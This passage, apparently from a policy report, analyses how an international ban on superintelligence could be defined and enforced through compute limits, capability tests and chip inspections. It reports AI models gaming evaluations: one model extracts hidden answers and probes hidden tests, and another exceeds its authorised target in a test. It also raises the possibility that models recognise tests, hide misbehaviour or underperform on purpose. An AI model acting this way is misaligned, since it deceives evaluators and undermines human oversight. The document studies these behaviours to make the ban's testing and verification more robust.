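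This is encouraging for compute limits, and it doesn't fit well with the idea that every ability needs ten times less compute each year. The compute needed may fall faster for some abilities than for others. But mathematical reasoning, the exception, is probably closer to AI research than most exam subjects are, so it could be the ability that matters. The boundary also describes very good models, while a single exceptional model would be enough to defeat a ban.

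A compute limit can therefore work as a prohibition, but only with a wide margin, exemptions for harmless projects, and some way to avoid having to keep lowering the limit. MIRI's agreement includes all three. It depends most on restricting research and keeping new methods out of monitored runs, because a ban that relied only on lowering the limit would eventually be unable to lower it further.

### Whether a ban would slow its own decay

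MIRI can lower its training limit from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP before it reaches the level that small, unmonitored clusters can easily match. If the danger began at exactly 10^24 FLOP with today's methods, and the compute needed fell tenfold a year, it would reach 10^22 in two years. For that to take the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* aims for, the compute needed could fall by a factor of no more than 1.26 a year. If the danger began at 10^27 FLOP, the factor could be as high as 1.78. Both rates are far slower than most current estimates of how fast the compute needed is falling.

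A cap might cause some of this slowdown without any rules on research. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without various improvements. Together, most of the improvements they tested raised efficiency less than tenfold. The largest gain came from switching from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers, the design behind current language models.

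The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew with the size of the training run. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this pattern and concluded that two changes, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data, explain 88% of the gains they could reconstruct. Much of the progress that looked like steady invention may have come from using a few ideas on ever larger runs. If so, progress would slow once a ban stopped runs from growing.

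The extrapolation is long, from runs of at most about 10^18 FLOP to 10^23. The experiments also leave out post-training and don't test better data, which Epoch AI suspects has produced the bulk of recent gains. Developers can keep filtering text and writing better training exercises under any compute cap, and they would have more reason to, since efficiency would be the only legal way to improve a general model.

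A related argument is that researchers need large runs to discover which ideas work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a review that found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. This might help a ban by limiting such work, but "a lot" of compute can still be far below a cap. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer estimated that training its larger model took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP, so researchers could repeat that run more than 40,000 times within a single 10^24 FLOP allowance. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would hardly interfere with experiments.

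AI systems could also do the research. Tadepalli modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. This requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double the research that AI can do per unit of compute, and AI to take over more kinds of task quickly enough. The central estimate is 1.07 doublings of this efficiency per doubling of research, just above the required 1, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress sustained itself in 49% of the simulations. But the model leaves out the compute needed for training runs and experiments, which a ban would restrict, so 49% may be too high under a strict cap.

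A cap alone would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it, and a low cap would slow it much more than a high one. Barnett similarly argues that governments would likely need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Such restrictions could target general capabilities and leave narrow uses alone.

### Measurements that would settle more of the dispute

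The most useful experiment would repeat the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues with training runs of 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, and include better data and post-training. If most improvements turned out to depend on making runs larger, a compute cap would keep marking the same level of danger for much longer than the yearly rates suggest. But if models kept improving without larger runs, a ban would have to rely mainly on restricting research.

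Forecasts by Scher and Shah offer a smaller test. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Scher predicted that by September 29, 2026, the least computation used to train a model that scored 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23. Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, and the leading models scored only 53 when it introduced the latest version in September 2026. Settling the forecasts fairly would require running the old tests on the new models.

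Exam scores are a poor measure of the abilities a ban targets. Governments would learn more by recording each year the least compute anyone has used to build a model that can carry out a serious cyberattack or a complete AI research project unaided. This total should include post-training and, for distilled models, the teacher's training. Governments should record the compute used during the test separately.

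An authority also needs to notice when progress speeds up. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace within two or three months, but they also got false alarms in 38% of the cases where the pace had not changed. A ban would leave fewer new models to measure, which could make detection slower and false alarms more common.

To test the effect of inference compute, researchers could take models trained with 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, run steadily more copies of them for longer, and see whether their performance on dangerous tasks levels off. If it levels off well below what larger models can do, training compute still limits what a model can do. If it keeps rising, a ban would also have to limit how people run existing models.

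## Whether capability tests measure what a ban needs to know

A ban on dangerous abilities doesn't go out of date when training gets cheaper, but it depends entirely on the tests. Even when a developer hides nothing and gives an honest tester full access, the tester can clear a model that has the forbidden ability (a false negative) or condemn one that lacks it (a false positive). Measurements from 2026 show that ordinary choices about how to run and score a test can change the verdict.

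### Scoring a model that cheats

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon". A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same supporting software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it used its interim submissions to find out about the hidden tests that METR would use to mark its work. The result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

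| Cheating attempts counted as | Estimated horizon | 95% range | Verdict under an imaginary 50-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | legal |
| missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | probably illegal, but uncertain |
| successes | over 270 hours | not given | illegal |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable for measuring honest work but may underrate a model that could have done the task properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

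METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It instead used other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This is a sensible way to judge safety, but it would provide weak evidence in a dispute over a ban, because a trend can't show whether a particular model follows it.

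A ban would do better to require testers to close the loophole and repeat the task before giving a score. Drafters should write that rule into the text in advance, because once the results are in, each government will know which way of counting favours its own developers.

### The software around the model

The software used to run a test can affect the result as much as the scoring method. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, with two sets of supporting software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard software, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other software also preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories to save space.

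The amount of reasoning that testers allowed also affected the score, but mainly with the standard software. At the "low" reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard software and 98.0% with the other software. An honest tester could have reported a score as low as 17.5% or as high as 99.9% for the same model on the same games, depending on the software and reasoning setting.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does on a test and what it can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports one in the company's model Sol. The benchmark's official software deleted Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves from long games. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

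OpenAI investigated because the score seemed too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. Under a ban, a low score would have kept the model legal, so OpenAI would have had no reason to investigate. The testers might not have noticed that the score was too low.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep its standard software: it allows models from different companies to be compared on equal terms. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, makes a similar choice. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of hacking tests so that it can compare results over time. AISI acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. It allows 100 million tokens in its larger simulations, and even there it expects more tokens to improve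 results.

Regulators enforcing a ban need to know the most that a model can do, so testers would have to use the best software available for each model. Developers could then complain of unequal treatment, because testers may be better at getting results from one company's models than from another's. That seems better than clearing a dangerous model because the testers left off a setting that its users can switch on.

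### The version that testers received

A developer may keep training a model while testers examine an earlier copy. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a copy saved later in development, which finished in 6 of 10.

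Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement. If the two copies were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in about 37% of such comparisons. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. However, AISI had other grounds for calling the newer copy stronger, because it also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

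Epoch AI also distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one released in April. It suggests that people disagreed over whether the model was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 partly because the two versions shared a name. If a ban cleared "Mythos Preview" by name, it could allow a version that nobody had tested.

A clearance should therefore cover only one set of parameters and expire when the developer changes them. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for company audits. Because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, they want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. A full examination after every minor update would be impractical, so a ban would also need a shorter test for small changes.

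### Faulty tests and exhausted tests

The tasks in a test may themselves be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that software engineers had screened to remove faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% had serious flaws. In one case, a correct answer failed unless it included a function whose name the instructions never mentioned.

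That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading models may have been close to the highest score a model could reach through skill alone. A ban on models scoring 85% or more might have allowed every model, however good it was at programming.

The test can also overstate a model's ability. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the official solution, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks, evidently because they had seen this material in training. A model can therefore score well partly from memory, and a ban could prohibit it for a skill it doesn't have.

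OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the replacement's tasks were also broken. Some tasks rejected correct work, and others checked so little that incomplete work passed. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 faulty tasks among the 731, while a panel of engineers found 249.

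FrontierMath, the set of difficult mathematics problems on which Astra scored 97.6%, had similar trouble. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. In the hardest tier, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. It keeps 41 of these private, and Astra's score matches 40 correct answers out of 41. The test can no longer distinguish Astra from a model that is far better at mathematics.

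A harder test can be just as uninformative. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests models on 68 conjectures that no one had settled by August 2026. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of them, or 3%. A ban needs a test on which models near the legal limit score somewhere in the middle, but Astra scored near the top of the easier test and near the bottom of this one.

Such tests are becoming harder to write. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises an argument by Greg Burnham that designers of reasoning tests must now give up at least one of four conveniences: using only text, setting short tasks, marking answers easily, and having human experts who outperform the AI. Easy marking would be the hardest to give up in a treaty, because rival governments would argue over the marks. The Erdős test keeps marking easy by having a computer check each proof, but this works only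 for questions with provable answers, and no computer can check in the same way whether a plan to disempower a government would succeed.

### From a test score to harm in the world

Even an accurate score may not show how a model would perform outside the test. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview's success shows that it can attack small, poorly protected networks once it has access. AISI says it can't tell from these tests whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

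In biology, the gap between tests and practice may be wider. AI models have outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which suggests they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters, and the other had only the internet.

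In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. Too few people succeeded to rule out that AI helped. The AI group's true success rate could have been anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times that of the other group. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken more than 300 people in each group.

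Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Combining the evidence across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The scientists' red line on weapons of mass destruction forbids AI that "substantially" increases someone's ability to design them. Officials would have to decide whether a factor of 1.4 is substantial, and whether to act when the true figure might be below 1.

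The trial also tested only one kind of user. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because physical skills are easier to learn by watching someone, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A trained biologist, or a novice with software designed for laboratory work, might have gained much more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, which is what a ban would need. By the time they published it in February 2026, developers had released newer models.

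### Why a failure shows less than a success

One completed attack shows that a model can carry out that attack under the conditions of the test, provided it did not cheat or remember the answer. But a model that fails all ten attempts may still be capable of the attack, because its true success rate could be as high as 26% and an attacker could keep trying.

A model may also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The earlier copy of Mythos Preview didn't finish Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI noted that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computer systems in the simulation, so the failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

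Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. METR observed that Sol was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassured METR, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse tendencies. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

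OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a drop of this kind. In a test of whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. The score alone doesn't show whether Astra is better behaved, as OpenAI believes, or better at recognising tests. Tests of ability have the same problem, because a model that deliberately underperformed would look weak.

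Testers can't remove all these doubts by testing models more aggressively, because tests of dangerous abilities can cause incidents, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Turning off refusals and adding better tools makes a test less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also makes an accident more serious. This is another reason to set the legal limit low, so that testers look for a weaker form of the ability and never have to elicit the full one.

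A result from ARC Prize's puzzle games also gives some support to the earlier objection that tests miss dangers nobody has thought of. Before releasing the games, ARC Prize expected AI to need more moves than people even when it solved them. With OpenAI's preferred software, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize misjudged an ability it had built the test to measure, so specialists could also overlook an ability they had never considered.

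### Margins, repeated tests and the burden of proof

Defenders of capability tests can answer that a ban doesn't need exact measurements if it leaves a wide enough margin. METR's figures for Sol suggest how wide that margin might need to be. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, but the true value could have been as high as 40. To be confident that no model exceeded 40 hours, a ban would have had to stop development when the estimate reached about 11. AISI calculates from METR's data that time horizons have been doubling about every 4.2 months. At that pace, the margin amounts to nearly eight months of progress, and it covers only the statistical uncertainty.

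Independent replication would catch mistakes by a single team and reduce the effect of chance, but it helps less if the second team uses the same materials. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded that faulty marking software had rejected correct answers from several versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Another team using the same software would have made the same error. A ban should therefore require the second team to write its own tasks and choose its own supporting software.

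Using several tests also helps, especially when they measure different things. On Epoch AI's combined index, Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall and in mathematics but trails it in software engineering. A single overall score could therefore hide a strength in one dangerous field. But one flaw in the test setup can lower a model's scores on every test. If the software deletes a model's reasoning after each step, for example, the model will probably do badly on tests of hacking, biology and research.

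The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. If officials had to prove that a model was over the limit, every weakness in the tests would help the developer. This is another reason to treat a model as forbidden until its developer shows it is under the limit, as suggested earlier. Under that rule, Sol would fail a 50-hour limit if METR left out the cheating attempts, because a range of 13 to 11,400 hours doesn't show that the model is under 50. OpenAI would then have a strong incentive to stop the cheating and produce a clearer result.

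The developer would still benefit from a low score, so it should also have to prove that the test was serious. Laboratories check a medical test by running it on a sample known to be positive. AI testers could likewise check that their software draws out a difficult but harmless skill that the model is known to have. If it doesn't, a low score on the dangerous tasks should be disregarded.

This burden also needs a limit, because no developer can prove that a model has no dangerous abilities of any kind, and a treaty that required such proof would forbid every model. The treaty should list the tests and results that are enough for clearance, even though a model that meets them all may still be dangerous in a way nobody foresaw.

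### How many errors a ban could tolerate

How often a test can be allowed to miss a forbidden model depends on the consequences of a miss. If an authority tests one model that is over the limit each year for 20 years, and its tests miss 5% of such models, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. If a single miss could be fatal, and governments wanted to keep the total risk to 1%, the tests could miss only about one forbidden model in 2,000. No authority could show that its tests were that good, because it would need thousands of models that it already knew to be over the limit.

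A margin makes the target more realistic. Suppose the limit is far enough below the real danger that a developer has to pass three separate tests between the two. If the tests' errors are independent, each test can miss 8% of the models it should catch, and all three will miss only about one in 2,000 (0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08). An authority could check the 8% figure by giving its testers 36 models known to have the ability, without telling them which ones these were. If the testers identified all 36, the authority could be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 8% of similar models.

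A ban can tolerate more false positives if most are corrected quickly. In the same example, 49 harmless models are tested each year. If the first test wrongly stopped 10% of them, about five developers a year would face a delay while another team examined their models. If that team wrongly confirmed a fifth of those decisions, the ban would forbid about one harmless model a year, or 2% of the total. Governments might accept that, but would be much less likely to accept five, especially if most of the models came from the same country. The margin would also forbid some safe models by design.

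The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. If one dangerous model in 100 could defeat every test, for example by recognising all of them, repeating the tests would not catch it. Over 20 years, the chance that at least one such model got through would be about 18%. That is too high for a danger that governments can't reverse, and nobody knows whether one in 100 is even the right order of magnitude.

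Capability tests can be safer as a guide for setting a compute limit than as a ban's only criterion. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose using a broad set of tests to detect when developers reach a given level of performance with less computation than before, so that officials can lower the limit. The researchers would still want a substantial safety margin, because the tests are imprecise. A model that hid a dangerous ability from the tests would still be subject to the compute limit, but it would be legal under a ban that relied on tests alone.

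## What an outside inspector can check under each definition

A government that suspects a rival of breaking a ban has to rely on what it can observe from outside and on whatever access the treaty obliges the rival to grant. It can't count on the developer to be honest or to give testers full access. Depending on how the ban defines forbidden AI, the government has to establish how many operations went into a model, what the model can do, or what its developers were trying to build.

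Existing laws offer little experience with outside checks on compute. The EU AI Act and the rescinded American executive order both relied on developers to report their own compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical mechanism in the EU, the United States or Britain for checking such figures or detecting unreported training runs.

### Finding the chips

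Outside inspectors have to work out a FLOP total from the number of chips, their locations and what they ran, because they can't see the total directly. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work into tracking new chips, finding existing chips that someone has hidden, and monitoring the chips that owners have declared.

New chips are the easiest to track. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Scher (2025) guesses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make all the main processors. Inspectors could record every chip that leaves those factories. China's growing chip industry will add factories to watch, but Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips in the next few years.

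Tracking new chips doesn't account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest can probably be traced too, which leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If those were all H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10^24 operations in about 42 minutes and 10^27 in a month, at the speed assumed earlier. Such a cluster is very unlikely, but even if inspectors found 99% of the missing chips, the remainder would be enough to exceed the lower limit in three days.

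Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI looked only for large data centres, and those it has located hold about 15% of the total.

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with several towers stands out. Smaller sites are harder to identify. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

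Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. This is one small study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a government hiding a site would also do more to conceal it than the owners of ordinary data centres do. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records would help if the local utility cooperated, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw steady power all day.

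Inspectors have better tools once an owner has declared its chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. Three receive the highest rating for effectiveness: visiting the site, asking the owner at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, and measuring how quickly a chip responds to a signal.

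The third method works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, then times the answer. If it arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. One slow answer proves little because the network may be congested, but repeated slow answers would justify a visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The method can't locate a chip that is still in a warehouse.

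Even an on-site inspection can be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs. A government attempting a similar deception would have far more resources than the defendants did.

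### Working out what a cluster ran

Inspectors can sometimes clear a cluster without knowing what it ran. A cluster of 100 H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a month at its maximum speed on 8-bit numbers, so it can't have completed a run of 10^24 FLOP in that time. A cluster of 1,000 could have performed about 5 × 10^24, so inspectors would need to know what it ran.

This is where the available methods are weakest. All three of the checks that Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective concern a chip's location. Of their two checks on its use, they rate one low and the other medium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds a similar gap in readiness:

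| Method | Readiness, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and trade data | available now | shipments with false papers |
| Registry of chips | near-term | chips sold before the registry began |
| Timing a chip's replies | near-term in software | chips in storage |
| Site inspection | available now | undeclared sites, staged equipment |
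| Power monitoring | available now for rough detection | small sites; the type of computing |
| Classifying workloads | available now if the owner cooperates; near-term if not | training disguised as other work |
| Proof of training | needs research and development | anything run on undeclared chips |
| Secure operation counters on chips | needs research and development | older chips without them |

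Workload classifiers recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. They have reached 95% accuracy on ten kinds of model, but researchers haven't systematically tested them against owners who try to disguise the work.

Slower connections between groups of chips could make cheating harder. Scher and colleagues note that training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so slow links would make it hard to train a large model on a cluster but could still allow it to run a finished one. Reinforcement learning weakens this distinction because much of its computation goes into generating attempts, which is inference.

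Proof of training would let inspectors check a developer's account of a training run. The chips would regularly save copies of the model's parameters, along with a digital fingerprint of each copy. Inspectors would choose a stretch of the run at random, repeat it from one saved copy and check whether the result matches the next one. Nobody has yet made such a protocol both efficient and provably secure.

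Inspectors would also have to account for all of a cluster's time. If the declared work took up only 24 of the 30 days that 1,000 H100s were available, the chips could have performed as many as 10^24 undeclared operations in the other six days, running at maximum speed.

Counters built into the chips would measure compute most directly. H100s already count operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and owners can access them through the chip's own software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. It argues that the secure counters needn't be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find. A state laboratory could alter a few chips but not thousands, so the greater danger is a back door added to a whole production run.

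Until such counters exist, inspectors can make a cruder check, confirming that a chip is switched off even if they can't tell what it computes when it is on. Scher and colleagues would require owners to power down any declared hardware that inspectors couldn't adequately monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the same last resort when they conclude that governments could control declared chips. This makes a compute limit enforceable at known sites even with today's tools, but it could shut down a great deal of legal computing, and rival governments would argue over whose data centres had to close.

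When training is spread over many small sites, the total compute is hard to count because each inspector or cloud company sees only a fraction of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the language model BLOOM could have looked like 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each could together reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they lost no time to communication. MIRI's definition would count them as one illegal cluster, but someone would have to discover that they were working together. Their network traffic might not reveal this, since the sites that trained the model INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier training.

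### Testing a rival's model

To check a capability line, an inspector needs access to the model itself. A government can open an account with a rival's public chatbot without permission, and one clear success at a forbidden task could be enough to show a breach. A failure would prove much less, because the developer decides what the public can use. Someone with an ordinary account would not have found Astra's restricted cyber abilities, for example. Outsiders also can't confirm which version answered them, and they can test a model only after its release.

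Supervised tests on the developer's computers could reveal more. The developer could turn off the model's refusals, show its private reasoning and let the testers fine-tune the model. The testers could also examine partly trained copies. But the developer would still control the computers, and could secretly substitute a weaker model or limit how long the real one reasoned.

Some chips have a protected area that even their owner isn't supposed to be able to alter. In principle, it could prove which test was run on which model and what the result was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that current versions on AI chips don't support work spread over several chips, which rules out most frontier models. One researcher has proposed another option for checking training records, a neutral computer that both governments trust.

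A full copy of the weights (the model's parameters) would remove most of the testers' dependence on the developer. They could run the model on their own machines, choose their own software, remove the model's refusals and repeat tests as often as they liked. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would have this access for monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer would have to hand over copies during training and the finished model on request.

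A government may tolerate giving inspectors full access to models well below the frontier. It would be far less willing to hand over its most capable model, since the inspectors could use it themselves or let it be stolen. Even with full access, their tests could miss a dangerous ability.

Both sides would have reasons to resist serious testing. Companies would want to protect their trade secrets, and governments their military models. Scher and colleagues expect that some armed forces and intelligence agencies may object to any monitoring of their data centres, even those unrelated to AI. Their draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, though they admit that other members may find this unfair. On the testers' side, a realistic hacking test might include software flaws that their government would not want to reveal on a rival's computer.

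Counting chips reveals much less than testing a model's capabilities. An inspector can check serial numbers and power use without learning how well a model hacks, which is an advantage of a compute threshold when governments distrust each other. MIRI's draft loses part of that advantage because it also requires disclosure of the code and data for monitored runs.

Even full testing access doesn't help inspectors with a model that the developer keeps secret. A government would first have to find the developer's computers, so enforcing a capability limit requires much of the same monitoring as enforcing a compute limit.

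Tests could still help expose breaches of the other rules. If a model with a declared total of 10^23 FLOP outperformed models trained with ten times as much compute, its developer might have used undeclared chips or forbidden methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) would treat such a result as a reason to investigate, not as proof, because researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it.

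### Proving what someone meant to build

Under a definition in words, inspectors could try to prove either that a finished system is a superintelligence or that someone is trying to build one. To prove the first, they need the same access as for a capability test, and then have to persuade others that the results fit the definition. They can look for evidence of an attempt to build one before training starts.

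People inside a project are probably the best source of information about it. Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most promising for finding secret projects. A treaty could reward whistleblowers the way one American financial regulator does. The regulator pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

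Insiders can reveal a hidden weapons programme, but they might come forward too late for a ban on superintelligence. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, more than a decade after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. When British and American experts visited Soviet laboratories in 1991, their hosts insisted that the work was defensive.

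Documents can show intent more precisely, and even a secret project tends to leave some because researchers need to record their ideas and experiments. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country could approve searches. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so a strong legal right to inspect may not reassure a suspicious government much.

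Purchases are easier to observe, but it is harder to tell what they are for. In 2002, American officials cited Iraq's orders of aluminium tubes as evidence that it was trying to enrich uranium. After the invasion, investigators concluded that the tubes were for conventional rockets. An order for 20,000 AI chips is at least as ambiguous, because the same chips can be used to train a new model or to run an existing one for customers.

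AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic. It argues that inspectors who work alongside laboratory staff, question them and examine the hardware could make unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. This is plausible for a declared laboratory, where many employees would know about a large run, but the argument doesn't apply to a secret site, where there would be no inspectors.

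Small research projects are harder to detect than large training runs. Scher cites Barnett's finding that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. Evidence from people matters most for projects this small. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could advance the frontier. That is few enough for governments to interview many of them. But if AI takes over the research, a secret project will need computers and hardly any people, so it will have fewer potential whistleblowers.

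MIRI would presume intent above its compute limit, so inspectors would not need a defector or an incriminating memo to prove it. They would still have to find the chips to show that the limit had been exceeded.

| Dividing line | What inspectors observe | From where | Before or after training | Access needed | Main way to miss a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute: supply of chips | production, sales, deliveries | factories and owners' records | before | factories and registers | chips sold before tracking began |
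| Compute: location | buildings, cooling, power, chip replies | satellites, utilities, timing servers | before or during | none for satellites; cooperation for the rest | a small or disguised site |
| Compute: use | workloads and saved training records | inside declared data centres | during or after | machines and logs | training on undeclared chips or across many sites |
| Capability: public access | answers to test tasks | anywhere online | after release | an ordinary account | the developer withholds the ability from the public |
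| Capability: supervised tests | performance with refusals off | the developer's machines | during or after | staff, settings, partly trained copies | the developer substitutes a weaker model |
| Capability: weights | performance after fine-tuning and repeated trials | the testers' machines | during or after | a full copy of the model | the tests fail to bring out the ability, or the model is secret |
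| Definition: intent | plans, messages, purchases, testimony | offices, suppliers, informants | before, during or after | searches, interviews, intelligence | few people know, or the project has a harmless label |
| Definition: capability | test results and a judgment on whether they fit the words | as for capability tests | during or after | as for capability tests | governments disagree over what the results mean |
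| Definition with MIRI's presumption | compute used and whether the run had permission | as for compute | before, during or after | as for compute | a project that stays below the limits |

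## Who interprets the line and who may move it

Inspectors can establish how much compute a developer used or how a model performed, but someone still has to decide whether the ban applies. In arms control, governments have reinterpreted a treaty's wording to allow a new weapon, and have argued for years over whether a rival exceeded a numerical limit.

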